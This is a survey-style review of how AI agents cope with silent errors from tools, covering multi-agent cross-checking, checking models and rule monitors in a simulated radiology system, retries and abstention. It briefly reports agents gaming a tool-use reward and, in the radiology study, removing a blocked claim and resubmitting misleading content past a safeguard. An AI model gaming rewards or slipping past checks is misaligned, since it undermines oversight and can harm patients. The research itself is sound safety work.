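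A published example shows how weak such checks can be. The draft mentioned small lung nodules and the classifier rated nodules as absent, but the final report still included them without noting the disagreement. When the agent asked about medical devices, CT-Chat answered yes, and the report stated that "catheters, tubes, lines, pacemakers, or surgical clips were present". This is almost exactly the checklist's wording, so CT-Chat may just have agreed with the question.

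Training improved the reports. On the main test set, RadAgent's F1 score averaged over 18 conditions was about 22 out of 100, 5.8 points above CT-Chat's. On scans from another hospital system, the untrained agent scored below CT-Chat on a version of F1 that pools all the conditions, and the trained agent scored above it. Both systems still make many errors. The reward combined the quality of the report with measures such as the variety of tools used and adherence to the checklist, but it did not directly measure how the agent handled a wrong tool output.

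### Errors after a tool call, before and after training

*MEDVISTAGYM* comes closest to measuring how training changes an agent's use of tool outputs. The project trained InternVL3-8B, the small model for which 73.8% of inspected errors involved faulty reasoning after a tool had run. The project's 15 tools include detectors, segmentation models and medical databases.

| InternVL3-8B | Average accuracy on six medical benchmarks |
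|---|---|
| Untrained, no tools | 54.7% |
| Untrained, with tools | 38.9% |
| Practice without tools | 52.7% |
| Fully trained, with tools | 63.1% |

Tools made the untrained model much worse, partly because of wrong tool outputs and partly because only 24.2% of its tool calls were valid. The model had to learn to call its tools correctly before it could learn when to doubt their outputs. After training, 99.0% of its calls were valid.

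The researchers then gave the trained model the questions that the untrained one had failed, and found that most kinds of error, including faulty reasoning after a tool call, were much rarer. This comparison favours the trained model, because even an equally weak model with different errors would have seemed to improve on those questions. Counting errors in a new sample of the trained model's answers would be a fairer test.

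One of the printed cases shows the trained agent rejecting two wrong outputs. The question concerned peroxisomes, tiny structures inside cells, but the segmentation tool marked nuclei and the detector marked whole cells. The agent noted both mismatches and answered correctly from the image and its knowledge of biology. Better judgement of tools would not have prevented the error in another case, where the tools correctly located a wrist fracture but the agent called it a Jones fracture, which is a foot injury.

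The reward strongly influences whether agents use tools at all. *MEDVISTAGYM* gives a bonus only when the agent uses a tool and answers correctly, which worked better than a bonus for any tool use. *ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that even this bonus can be too generous, because an agent can earn it by calling a tool on a question it could have answered without one.

Before training, the researchers measured where tools were needed. The model first attempted each question 16 times without tools. If it was right at most half the time, it made eight more attempts with tools available. The bonus was 0.5 for questions it repeatedly solved with a tool but hardly ever without one, 0.2 for questions it solved only once with a tool, and zero for ordinary questions. When the researchers instead gave 0.2 on every question, the agent did more pointless operations, such as displaying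 the same image again. That version scored 77.0% on V\*Bench, compared with 85.9% for the version with selective bonuses. With no bonus at all, tool calls fell to zero.

TEA-CXA had no such bonus, but its tools were far more accurate than the agent alone, so calling them was usually worthwhile. Mao and colleagues' rewards address whether to call a tool, but do not directly reward an agent for rejecting a false output.

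### When a developer replaces a tool

An agent's learned trust in its tools can become outdated. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that their agent is optimised for the tools it had during training and may perform less well as the toolbox changes. They suggest repeating the training whenever the tools change substantially.

The danger depends on what the agent has learned. If it has learned to side with Lingshu in every conflict, it gains nothing when a developer replaces MedGemma with a better model. If an update makes Lingshu less accurate, the agent becomes less accurate too, and in normal use it receives no reward that would correct its preference. An agent that compares each reply with the image should adapt better, because its judgement depends less on the tool's record. The same applies if the tools stay the same but a hospital's new scanner makes one of them less reliable.

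The only direct test among these projects is encouraging but narrow. *MEDVISTAGYM* replaced MedSAM with SAM2, a similar segmentation model that its trained agent had not used before. On SLAKE, the agent's accuracy was 72.8% with SAM2 and 72.5% with MedSAM. On another benchmark, it was 64.5% with SAM2 and 65.1% with MedSAM. The agent could evidently operate a similar tool without retraining. But because accuracy was about equal with both tools, the test could not show whether the agent would notice a less reliable replacement.

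### Why training did less for web search

The results for visual agents look better than the web search results in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, but they measure accuracy with the tools' natural errors. None of them shows how often agents accept planted false outputs. A trained visual agent could score higher overall and still accept a plausible false reading as often as before. Even TEA-CXA chose the wrong tool in 63 of its 174 conflicts.

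The amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference. TEA-CXA trained on about 412 questions at a time, slightly fewer than the search experiment that used the same algorithm. The basic reward was also similar, since both rewarded correct final answers.

The two agents could learn different things from that reward. TEA-CXA's tools had stable strengths and weaknesses, and when their outputs conflicted, at least one had to be wrong. In the search experiment, the same tool returned true results for some questions and false ones for others. The agent had no second source and no stable pattern to learn, so it could only rely on its own knowledge. Visual agents that receive the image also have the image itself as evidence, which a false tool output does not change.

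More recent work on search agents changes both the training material and the reward. *EchoSpec* (2026) trains them on altered document collections with known target answers, starts with examples of verification, and penalises wrong guesses. A penalty of this kind gives the agent a reason to abstain. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *k* and abstaining earns 0, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above

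*k* / (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 1, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with *k* = 3, only if it is more than 75% sure. TEA-CXA's reward creates no such threshold. A wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing for accuracy, so a guess can only help.

However, adding a penalty may not be enough. *EchoSpec* identifies a problem with the usual way of comparing attempts, which divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. If half the attempts at a question abstain and half are wrong, they score +1 and −1 regardless of the penalty's size. The threshold that the penalty was meant to set can therefore disappear during training.

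## Several agents that check one another and their visual tools

A developer who cannot retrain the models can have several of them answer the same question and treat disagreement as a sign of a possible error. *DART* (Sivakumaran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this and also uses the disagreements to choose which specialist tools to call. Its three agents, Qwen2.5-VL, MiniCPM-o and Ovis2, are small general vision-language models that all receive the image. The tools include an object finder, an object detector, a text reader and a model for spatial relations. A fourth general model, InternVL2.5, serves as three more tools, which describe scenes, list the attributes of objects and draw inferences.

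### One question about a parking meter

In a printed example, the agents receive a photograph of a parking meter and the question "When does meter enforcement have their days off?" The correct answer is "weekends".

Each agent first answers alone, giving its reasoning and a confidence between 0 and 1. Only Ovis2 gets the answer right. A text-only language model, the recruiter, then compares the three replies. It finds that they disagree about the writing on the meter and calls the text reader, which returns "M-F 9am-6pm".

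The same language model, with a different prompt, compares each agent's reply with each tool's output and gives 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. The average is the agent's agreement score:

*S*<sub>i</sub> = (*s*<sub>i1</sub> + … + *s*<sub>im</sub>) / *m*

Here *m* is the number of tool outputs. Only one tool ran in this example, so each agent's score had to be 0 or 1.

The agents then read all the replies, the tool's output and the scores, and answer again. Finally, an aggregator (another copy of Ovis2) looks at the image and chooses among the new answers. In this case it chose "weekends".

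The table compares DART with the best single agent and with a debate. In the debate, the same three agents discuss the question without tools, and a judge model picks the answer. The first three benchmarks cover everyday photographs, college-level problems, and questions that are easy for people but hard for models. M3D uses three-dimensional medical scans, and for it the researchers added the medical model MedGemma-4B to the tools.

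| Benchmark | Best single agent | Debate with a judge | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 64.6 | 65.5 | 68.9 |
| MMMU | 60.8 | 63.1 | 65.5 |
| NaturalBench | 80.1 | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| M3D | 56.4 | 53.4 | 57.8 |

Without any tool outputs, the A-OKVQA score fell to 65.7, about the same as for debate. The four specialists alone raised it to 66.7 and the three general-purpose tools alone left it at 65.6, so most of the gain depended on having both. Removing only the agreement scores lowered the result by 1.1 points, or about 12 of the 1,135 questions. Further rounds of discussion did not help. The full procedure took about 33 seconds per question, compared with 0.2 seconds for Qwen2.5-VL alone.

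### When the referee is wrong

DART uses its tools to settle disagreements between agents. The recruiter's prompt describes the text reader as a tool that "Can correctly read all text in an image" and the spatial model as having "perfect understanding". During the discussion, the agents have to treat tool outputs as factual unless they notice something wrong.

If the text reader had misread "M-F" as "M-S", Ovis2's correct answer would probably have scored 0, and any wrong answer that matched the misreading would probably have scored 1. The agents could still have checked the meter in the photograph, but two of the three had already got the question wrong on their own.

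Sivakumaran and colleagues did not plant false tool outputs, so nobody knows how often DART would resist one. The results on medical scans give some reason for concern:

| Type of question in M3D | Qwen2.5-VL alone | Debate with a judge | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane of the scan | 91.2 | 79.5 | 92.8 |
| Phase of the scan | 33.5 | 32.0 | 40.7 |
| Organ | 49.7 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Abnormality | 60.0 | 61.2 | 55.9 |
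| Location | 47.7 | 51.7 | 51.8 |

On questions about abnormalities, DART did worse than both the debate and its own best agent. This would be explained if its medical tool, MedGemma, misled the agents, but we can't rule out other explanations without knowing MedGemma's accuracy on the same questions.

Agreement with the tools was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. The agreement scores differed from actual accuracy by 49 percentage points on average, compared with 39 points for the agents' stated confidence. Seeing the agreement scores did make the agents' stated confidence somewhat more accurate, reducing its gap from 46 points to 39.

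A specialist referee needs to be accurate on the questions that divide the agents, but the case for using one rests on specialists being better at perception in general. The pictures that divide the agents are probably harder than average for the specialists too, so a benchmark score for the text reader or detector may overstate how well it settles disputes.

### When the agents share an error

If all three agents misread the meter in the same way, the recruiter has no dispute to resolve, so it has no reason to call the text reader. Sivakumaran and colleagues do not report how often the agents agreed on a wrong answer, but the earlier calculation for an agent and a specialist can be extended to three agents.

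Suppose that each of *n* agents is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. A share *c* of questions defeats all of them, perhaps because of blur, and on the rest each agent errs independently with probability *e*. The chance that all of them are wrong is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*e*<sup>*n*</sup>

| Three agents, each 80% accurate | All three wrong | Share of unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent errors (*c* = 0) | 0.8% | 1.5% |
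| 10% of questions defeat all three (*c* = 0.1) | 10.1% | 13.8% |

Adding more agents with the same weakness can't bring the 10.1% below 10%. The *HumanSightBench* results suggest that shared failures on this scale are realistic. On open questions, the agents might at least give different wrong answers, and their disagreement would reveal a problem.

Using different models helps. In DART, three copies of Ovis2 disagreed an average of 0.49 times per question and scored 65.3 on A-OKVQA, while the three different models disagreed 1.32 times and scored 68.9. The mixed team may also have done better because its members know different things, so the whole difference can't be credited to better error detection.

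### Looking for doubt inside each answer

A system can also estimate how uncertain each reply is, which could expose a weak answer even when the agents agree. *GAM-Agent* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) does this numerically. Three experts examine the objects, the scene and any text in an image, and three critics check facts, completeness and logic. All six are the same base model with different prompts.

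A language model writes its reply one token at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. GAM-Agent calculates uncertainty from these probabilities:

*U* = average over all tokens of [α*H* + β(1 − Δ)]

*H* is the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many options. Δ is the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and α and β set the weight of each part. Suppose that α = β = 0.5 and an expert is reading the day on a carton of eggs. If it gives "18" a probability of 90% and "13" a probability of 10%, this token contributes about 0.26. If it gives each 50%, the token contributes 0.85.

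Averaging can hide that doubt. If the other 19 tokens of a 20-token reply contribute 0.05 each, the reply scores only 0.09, even though the expert is guessing the date. When the probabilities are unavailable, the system counts hedging words instead, which makes the score depend even more on phrasing.

Each expert's weight falls as its uncertainty rises:

*w*<sub>i</sub> = *e*<sup>−λ*U*<sub>i</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>−λ*U*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>−λ*U*<sub>2</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>−λ*U*<sub>3</sub></sup>)

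Here λ controls how strongly uncertainty counts. The system starts a debate if the weighted average uncertainty is too high or the experts conflict. The critics then comment, the experts revise their arguments, and the system recalculates the weights, usually for no more than three rounds.

Zhang and colleagues report that GAM-Agent raised scores on MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding, from 82.6% to 89.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 83.1% to 87.0% for GPT-4o. DebUnc, an earlier debate method that also uses uncertainty, reached 87.7% with Qwen and 86.2% with GPT-4o. The advantage over DebUnc is doubtful, because GAM-Agent scored only 86.5% with Qwen in a separate experiment with the same limit of three rounds.

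That experiment also suggests that the weights contribute little by themselves. Without debate, the score was 83.0%, barely above the base model's, and the first round of debate raised it to 86.2%.

### Confident experts and approving critics

Zhang and colleagues report two failures. In the first, the system was asked which of two pictures was more colourful, a kitchen or a stingray in deep blue water. The object and scene experts chose the underwater picture for its vivid blue. The text expert found no text and recommended leaving itself out. The system chose the underwater picture, but the answer key gave the kitchen.

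| Expert | Uncertainty, colourful picture | Uncertainty, two rhinoceroses |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Scene | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Text | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The text expert had the lowest uncertainty in the first case, so the formula gave it the largest weight regardless of λ. Its score, 0.0832, recurs for five replies in the printed cases and is probably what the word-counting method gives any reply without hedging words. An expert with nothing to contribute can therefore look more certain than one that has examined the picture.

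The average uncertainty in this case was below 0.15, GAM-Agent's default threshold for ending a debate. The critics also accepted the answer. The fact checker confirmed that the blue tones were more vivid, the logic checker approved the reasoning, and the completeness checker only suggested naming the main colours.

In the second failure, the system answered that two rhinoceroses were the same colour. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to the way light and texture affect how colours look. The completeness checker suggested mentioning this effect, but as a detail to add rather than as an objection, and the answer stayed the same.

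"Colourful" is subjective, and the first answer is arguably defensible. Even so, the two cases show that confident experts and critics built from one model can accept the same interpretation, though not how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues report calibration errors as low as 3 percentage points on MMBench, but a system that is right 90% of the time can score this well by claiming 90% confidence in every answer, including the wrong ones.

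### An orchestrator that can override its workers

*Compositional Reasoning via Joint Image and Language Decomposition* (Kanda, Dalal and colleagues, 2026) describes REDI, a system that gives more authority to the agent that writes the final answer. An orchestrator sends questions to workers for segmentation, depth, colour and material, and to a worker that receives only text. In the main experiments, GPT-4V serves as the orchestrator and all the workers. Specialist models prepare the images for the workers, for example by turning a photograph into a depth map.

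Each visual worker gives an answer and a verbal level of confidence, and tries again if its confidence is too low. The orchestrator then checks the replies for inconsistencies, fills in missing details, and overrides replies that conflict. Unlike the text-only agent in MultiMedRes, the orchestrator also has the original image, and it is prompted to check whether the answer fits that image.

REDI raised GPT-4V's accuracy from 45.2% to 61.2% on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with coloured shapes. In samples of 100 questions, visual perception errors fell from 16 to 8, while errors in combining information fell only from 6 to 5.

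To test whether the orchestrator could cope with failing workers, Kanda and colleagues made every worker reply that it knew nothing. Accuracy fell to 44.8%, almost exactly that of GPT-4V alone, so the orchestrator could evidently still function without its workers. The test covered missing information but not wrong information, such as a worker reporting "metal" for a rubber sphere, which could mislead the orchestrator. Kanda and colleagues acknowledge that errors in segmentation or depth can carry through to the final answer.

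A printed example shows why overrides are hard to judge. The question is whether a large rubber cylinder and a large matte sphere are the same colour. The material worker describes the cylinder as pink, while the colour worker describes it as teal and the sphere as purple. The orchestrator answers "yes" because both look red. This could be a successful override, but the example does not include the correct answer. The two workers also label the objects differently, so they may have described different ones.

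### Choosing the cue that changes the answer

In *Draft and Refine with Visual Experts*, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) test the model's behaviour instead of using a referee or critic. A vision-language model drafts an answer. Four specialists then each mark up the image, for instance with boxes or outlines, and the model answers again using each marked-up version. The system keeps the answer that depends most on the relevant part of the image, or the draft if no specialist increases that dependence.

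To measure dependence, the system hides parts of the image and compares the model's answers:

*U* = α*D* + (1 − α)*K*

*D* is the average change in the answer when the system hides regions relevant to the question. *K* is the average similarity between answers when it hides irrelevant regions. The weight α, between 0 and 1, depends on how clearly the relevant regions stand out. A high *U* means that the answer changes when the system hides relevant regions but stays similar when it hides irrelevant ones.

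This could help against the kind of neglect seen in DeepEyes, but it does not show that the evidence is true. If a detector outlines only four of six eggs and the model answers "four", this wrong answer may depend strongly on the egg carton and so receive a high *U*.

Jeong and colleagues found modest gains for most of the seven models they tested. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, rose from 84.0% to 85.5% on VQAv2, a benchmark of general questions about photographs. The older model IDEFICS gained ten points on VQAv2 but fell from 43.3% to 36.7% on VizWiz, which includes many unanswerable questions. The marked-up images had led it to answer questions it had previously called unanswerable, so relying more on visual evidence can make a model answer questions it had correctly declined.

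### Teams that do worse than a single pass

Adding agents also adds messages, and each message can introduce an error. *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Shared-State Collaboration in Resource-Constrained Visual Agents* (Zhou, 2026) measured this with CoSee, a system whose agents write notes on a shared board. In the two-agent version, a scanner records evidence and a checker looks for contradictions. A final step produces an answer from the image and the notes.

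The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Method | Slides | Charts |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 68.0% | 13.9% |
| One agent with notes | 68.5% | 8.1% |
| Two agents with shared notes | 57.0% | 12.0% |
| One agent with checked notes | – | 13.1% |

Two agents did worse than a single pass on both tasks. The same was true of the other three models tested, except that Qwen3-VL-8B scored slightly higher with two agents on open-ended web questions. All the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and each call could produce at most 32 tokens, so larger models with longer outputs might collaborate better.

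One cause was that the model treated a wrong note as evidence. The checker could add a correction to the board, but it could not remove the original note. Zhou therefore tried a stricter procedure on the chart questions. The same small model judged whether the image supported each proposed note, and the system discarded any note without clear support. This recovered 5.0 of the 5.8 points lost to notes, but it did not beat the single pass.

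In a sample of 100 notes, 92% of the notes the check accepted were actually supported, but it accepted only 64% of all the supported notes. This strictness was useful because discarding a good note did little harm, since the model could still answer from the chart.

Zhou concludes that light verification is the minimum needed to stop errors from spreading. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that light verification prevented most of the damage when one agent read charts. Zhou did not test it with two agents, where the loss on slides was largest.

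Checking whether the image supports a note can also pass notes that are true but irrelevant. In one example, the question was how many people strongly favoured the death penalty, and the correct answer was 1,379. The agent noted that "27% strongly favor" it, then answered 27. The percentage came from the chart, so such a check could well have passed the note.

### When a second opinion is independent enough

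A second opinion can expose an error only if it does not repeat it. If *a* is the agent's accuracy and *b* is the share of questions on which both the agent and the checker are wrong, the checker is right on this fraction of the agent's errors:

1 − *b* / (1 − *a*)

In the earlier example, where the agent is 80% accurate and the specialist 85%, the fraction is 85% if their errors are independent (*b* = 3%) but only 50% if both are wrong on 10% of questions. A developer can measure *b* on images with known answers, ideally including many blurred or cluttered ones. Counting disagreements, as Sivakumaran and colleagues did, is not enough to determine *b*, because two agents can disagree when both are wrong.

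Giving agents different names and roles does little to make them independent if they share a model and evidence, as GAM-Agent's approving critics illustrate. It's better to use models with different training or to give the agents different evidence. REDI's workers are all GPT-4V, but a depth map can reveal something that isn't obvious in the photograph. CoSee's check used the same model and chart, yet it helped because deciding whether a chart supports a note is easier than answering the original question.

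Opinions also have to be independent when the system compares them. In DART, the agents' accuracy on A-OKVQA rose from between 55.7 and 61.3 before their discussion to between 66.8 and 69.2 afterwards. But by then they had read the same tool outputs and one another's answers, so a single false reading could have persuaded all three. Agreement after the discussion is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between their first answers.

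When an independent checker finds a problem, the system must be able to act on it. CoSee's stricter check could keep a bad note off the board, whereas GAM-Agent's completeness checker brought up the effect of lighting but the answer didn't change. However, if the system always sided with the checker, the checker would just be another referee. When neither side has clearly better evidence, it is safer to get a new reading from a different source or to abstain.

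## Catching silent errors from outside the model, and what to do next

Running several agents on every question is a slow way to catch a tool's mistakes. A warning in the prompt, a set of fixed rules or a single checking model takes less compute. But each of these can only give the system a reason to doubt an output, and the system still has to decide what to do with it.

### A broken calculator and a short warning

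In *Tools Fail*, Sun and colleagues tested the easiest of these options in 2024. They gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and a calculator's output. When the calculator was broken, it returned a number with the wrong digit, magnitude or sign, and no error message. In one version, the prompt warned the model that the tool could be wrong and asked it to verify the tool's output. The table gives accuracy when the models reasoned step by step.

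| Model | No calculator | Broken calculator | Broken calculator, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80% | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 86% | 89% |
| Command-R | 52% | 29% | 42% |
| Command-R+ | 76% | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90% | 93% | 95% |

The researchers then asked the models only to accept or reject outputs, half of which were wrong. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models judged 62% to 92% of the outputs correctly. With the warning, the range was 64% to 95%. The larger models rejected most wrong results, even on problems they could not solve themselves. When given warnings or similar cues, the smaller models also rejected many correct results.

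The warning had almost no effect on vision tasks. It can prompt a model to redo a sum it can do, but it can't help the model see an image more accurately. When two models used the household robot's camera image to judge its object detector and action planner, the warning changed their scores on the detector by one point at most, and adding the detector's raw confidence lowered them by two to four points. The models also rejected many outputs whose errors did not matter for the robot's task.

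Even outside vision, the benefit may not carry over to longer tasks. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) prompted two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every tool result during multi-step tasks. The share of faults they detected rose by 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Kraishan suggests that judging one output on request is easier than spotting an anomaly while carrying out a plan.

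### Rules and a checking model in a radiology department

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, put the check between the agent and the patient's record. Six agents worked in a simulated radiology information system on three kinds of task: recording whether a finding had been communicated, drafting the radiology contribution to a tumour board (a meeting that plans cancer treatment), and updating the status of a recommended follow-up.

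The 48 cases were synthetic and contained only text, so no vision model was involved. For 43 of them, the researchers made a second version with one misleading document, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. The letter resembles a specialist model's wrong reading because it is plausible, well formed and carries no sign of error.

Each agent attempted all 91 versions under three levels of protection. The first had only standard system checks, such as access permissions. The second added 11 fixed rules that checked, for example, whether a cited report existed and was current. The third added a checking model, Gemma-4-31B, which compared each proposed entry with the sources and looked for changes such as "possible" becoming "definite". A blocked entry went back to the agent with a reason, and the agent could revise it twice.

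| Protection | Tasks with a serious error | Blocked actions | Justified blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard checks only | 19.4% | 0 | – |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| Fixed rules and checking model | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

A serious error is one that could immediately affect the patient's care. With standard checks only, agents made a serious error in 14.9% of the ordinary versions and 25.0% of the misleading ones. The serious error rate depended more on the choice of agent than on the safeguards, ranging from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3.

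The 2.8-point reduction from the rules alone could be due to chance. The checking model produced a further 3.5-point reduction that is probably not due to chance, although this conclusion comes from an exploratory analysis that pooled all six agents.

About two thirds of the blocks were false alarms. With both safeguards, agents were blocked unnecessarily 404 times in 546 tasks, or roughly twelve times for each task spared a serious error. The false alarms did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed correctly, because the agents could revise and resubmit. If every block had gone to a radiologist instead, radiologists would have done more than one review per task on average.

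With both safeguards in place, 17.4% of the misleading versions still ended with a serious error. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of these tasks whether or not an error followed, and 58% of the false statements in serious errors cited it as their source. A statement that cites the wrong letter still satisfies a rule that every statement must have a source.

Of the 170 tasks with at least one justified block, 41 still ended with a serious error, for instance because the agent removed the blocked claim and resubmitted the misleading content. In the case of the collapsed lung, MiniMax M3 avoided a serious error only because it never saved a summary. The safeguards wrongly blocked its summary four times, and it then asked for clarification and ended the task.

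A stronger checking model did not reduce serious errors in a smaller test. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Gemma for two of the agents, it blocked about half as many actions as Gemma had, and serious errors rose by 2.1 points. Eminovic and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors look well supported, so a more capable checker has little basis for blocking them. However, the result is also compatible with a modest benefit, a reduction of up to about four points.

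### Errors that break no rule

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) shows more directly where rules stop working. Its program derives rules from normal tool outputs, such as that a price is always positive, that an order's status comes from a short list, or that one field is a fixed multiple of another. When a new output breaks a rule, the program attaches a notice that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use, though the agent can ignore the notice.

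The researchers tested the program on faults it was not designed for. Someone who had not seen the types of rule wrote these faults, basing them on real incidents. The program detected about 46% of them. It caught 25 of 30 violations that a rule about structured values could express (83%), but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text (22%).

Whether a check can catch an error depends less on the output's format than on whether the error breaks a regularity. If a specialist reports "four eggs" for a carton that contains six, the output is a structured value, but no rule about valid counts will catch the mistake, because four is a valid count. The examples below apply this reasoning to a chest X-ray specialist.

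| Wrong output | Regularity it breaks |
|---|---|
| Probability of effusion: 1.3 | Probabilities cannot exceed 1 |
| A box that extends beyond the image | Boxes lie inside the image |
| "No effusion", then "moderate effusion" | An absent finding has no severity |
| "No effusion" when fluid is present | None |
| "Mild" for a severe finding | None |

A classifier that picks from a fixed list of labels will mostly make errors of the last two kinds. The 22% may therefore be optimistic for a specialist that returns a well-formed but wrong diagnosis.

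Catching a silent error requires evidence other than the specialist model's output, usually the image. *CXRAgent* (2025) has a validator that checks the X-ray for evidence supporting or contradicting each tool's statement, then attaches a confidence rating in words. The validator uses a general model rather than a separate specialist one, so its ratings depend on how well that general model reads X-rays.

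### Noticing an error and recovering from it

Kraishan measured separately whether models noticed a tool error and whether they recovered from it. Six models worked through 24 tasks in areas such as file systems and travel booking. In each faulty run, one tool call went wrong once. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases when the tool returned an error message and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may reflect general wariness.

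Models recovered from faults about as often when they noticed them (55.6% of runs) as when they didn't (55.7%). Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left files, bookings and other data in the same state as a run without a fault. Among faults of the same type, runs in which the model noticed the fault recovered somewhat more often, but this was partly due to differences between models.

After a silent error, 60.4% of runs recovered, close to the 63.3% agreement between two runs without any fault. This is only limited reassurance, because a wrong value that the agent merely repeats to the user changes no files or bookings, yet it can make the whole result wrong when the task is to answer a question about a picture.

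Panthi and Abdelfattah found a similar gap in their measures. In their tests based on real incidents, wrong values spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs where they could be traced, and about two thirds of those runs still counted as successful.

### Asking again

The simplest fallback is to repeat the request. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models partly completed e-commerce tasks in which one earlier tool result was plausible but wrong. The models succeeded in 28% to 40% of these tasks, compared with 72% to 83% when the result was right.

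The models noticed the error in only 21% to 34% of cases. When they noticed it, they succeeded 65.5% of the time if they called the same tool again and 38.7% if they did not. The models chose whether to repeat the call, so some of that difference may come from easier tasks. An extra instruction to question each result before using it made three models repeat calls more often but raised their success only slightly.

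The researchers had designed the tools to return the correct value the second time. A second call to a vision specialist can usually correct an error only if the agent changes something, such as the crop, the wording or a detection threshold. VisHarness did this by replacing "teacup" with a fuller description, but that was a selected example. No one seems to have measured how often a changed request corrects a planted error from a vision specialist.

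### Using another specialist

Agents are better at switching tools when reminded of the alternatives. In a test with simulated tool failures, Panthi and Abdelfattah's notices, which list alternative tools, raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. After a notice, the agent next used a listed alternative in 48.6% of cases and repeated the call in 14.0%.

The list of alternatives accounted for the gain. Without it, the notice had no measurable effect, and adding it back raised completion by 11.4 points. A detailed description of the fault did no better than a general caution, though the test could have missed a moderate difference. On tasks without faults, five tasks went from failure to success with false notices, and five went from success to failure.

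A record of how tools fail can help too. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, customer-service tasks in which tools often failed and some needed a substitute. It completed 31.9% of the tasks, and 43.6% when given a list of substitutes and statistics on how often it had recovered from each kind of failure. Training raised this to 45.5%. Six of the nine kinds of failure came with an explicit error, so the results are weaker evidence about silent ones.

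These tools mostly look up stored information, so a substitute can return the same fact. But two vision specialists can both be wrong about a blurred image. The closest evidence from vision is the modest gain of TEA-CXA, the trained X-ray agent. It consulted both of its tools on every question, so the result doesn't show how well a second specialist works when it is called only after the first one's answer is doubted.

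### Answering without the tool

An agent can also discard the output and rely on its own reading. This could have prevented many errors in the calculator experiment, where GPT-3.5 solved 80% of the problems alone but only 46% with the broken calculator. ToolGate skips some tool calls in advance, without seeing the output.

Whether discarding helps depends on the specialist's accuracy on the outputs that a check flags, rather than on its overall accuracy. Suppose a specialist is right 85% of the time and a check flags 60% of its wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the check flags 90 wrong ones and 85 right ones, so the specialist is right on only 49% of the flagged cases. An agent that is right on 80% of those cases should answer them itself. If the system copies the specialist on the unflagged cases, its accuracy would then rise from 85% to 90.5%.

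If the check catches only 22% of the wrong outputs, the gain shrinks to about 0.9 points. The gain could disappear if the flagged images are also harder than average for the agent.

Text-only agents can hardly use this fallback, and agents that see the image can rely too much on their own reading of it. Ma and colleagues examined 370 difficult questions that a trained model got wrong both with and without access to its cropping tool. On 271 of them, the model did not call the tool even when it was available.

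### Abstaining

A "don't know" instruction, like the one given to BLIP-2, relies on the model's answer to show when it is uncertain. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, looked for signs of uncertainty in the model's internal activations instead. They studied questions about text in images and videos, where an error can be dangerous. Misreading "50 mph" as "60 mph", for example, could cause an accident.

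One method trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations at each layer of a vision-language model to predict whether the model's answer is correct. The five best probes then vote on whether to give the answer or abstain. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on OCRBench v2, a broad test of text reading, reconstructed from the published rates.

| Per 1,000 questions | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong |
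|---|---|---|
| System answers | 321 | 90 |
| System abstains | 121 | 468 |

Without the probes, the model would have been right on about 44% of the questions. With them, it answered only 41% of the questions and got 78% of those right. When the same model was instructed to say "I don't know" when uncertain, it abstained on almost none.

Yao and colleagues report that the probes made the right choice between answering and abstaining 7.6% more often than the best alternative. The gain is smaller when each model is compared with its own best alternative. Averaged over four datasets, the probes were right 75.0% of the time for Qwen, compared with 72.2% for a version of Qwen trained to judge answers. For Gemma 3 12B, they were right 72.7% of the time, compared with 71.4% for checking whether five sampled answers agreed.

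The probes' accuracy also depended on their training data. Those trained for Qwen on charts, maps and web pages were right 76.3% of the time on similar material but only 53.7% on the other datasets. Checking whether sampled answers agree needs no training and scored 68.0% on those datasets. Probes also require access to the specialist's internal activations, which most commercial services don't provide.

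There is much less evidence on whether agents stop when they can't complete a task. Chen and colleagues made some tasks impossible by blocking every useful tool, but used these tasks only for training. The existing benchmarks gave no credit for stopping correctly, so the reported scores don't show whether the agents learned to do this.

### Handing the case to a person

Sending every doubtful case to a person is simple, but it may waste their time, or they may be no better at the case than the model. *MPD²-Router* (2026), on screening for the eye disease glaucoma, argues that a system must judge both whether the model is unsure and whether the person is likely to improve the result.

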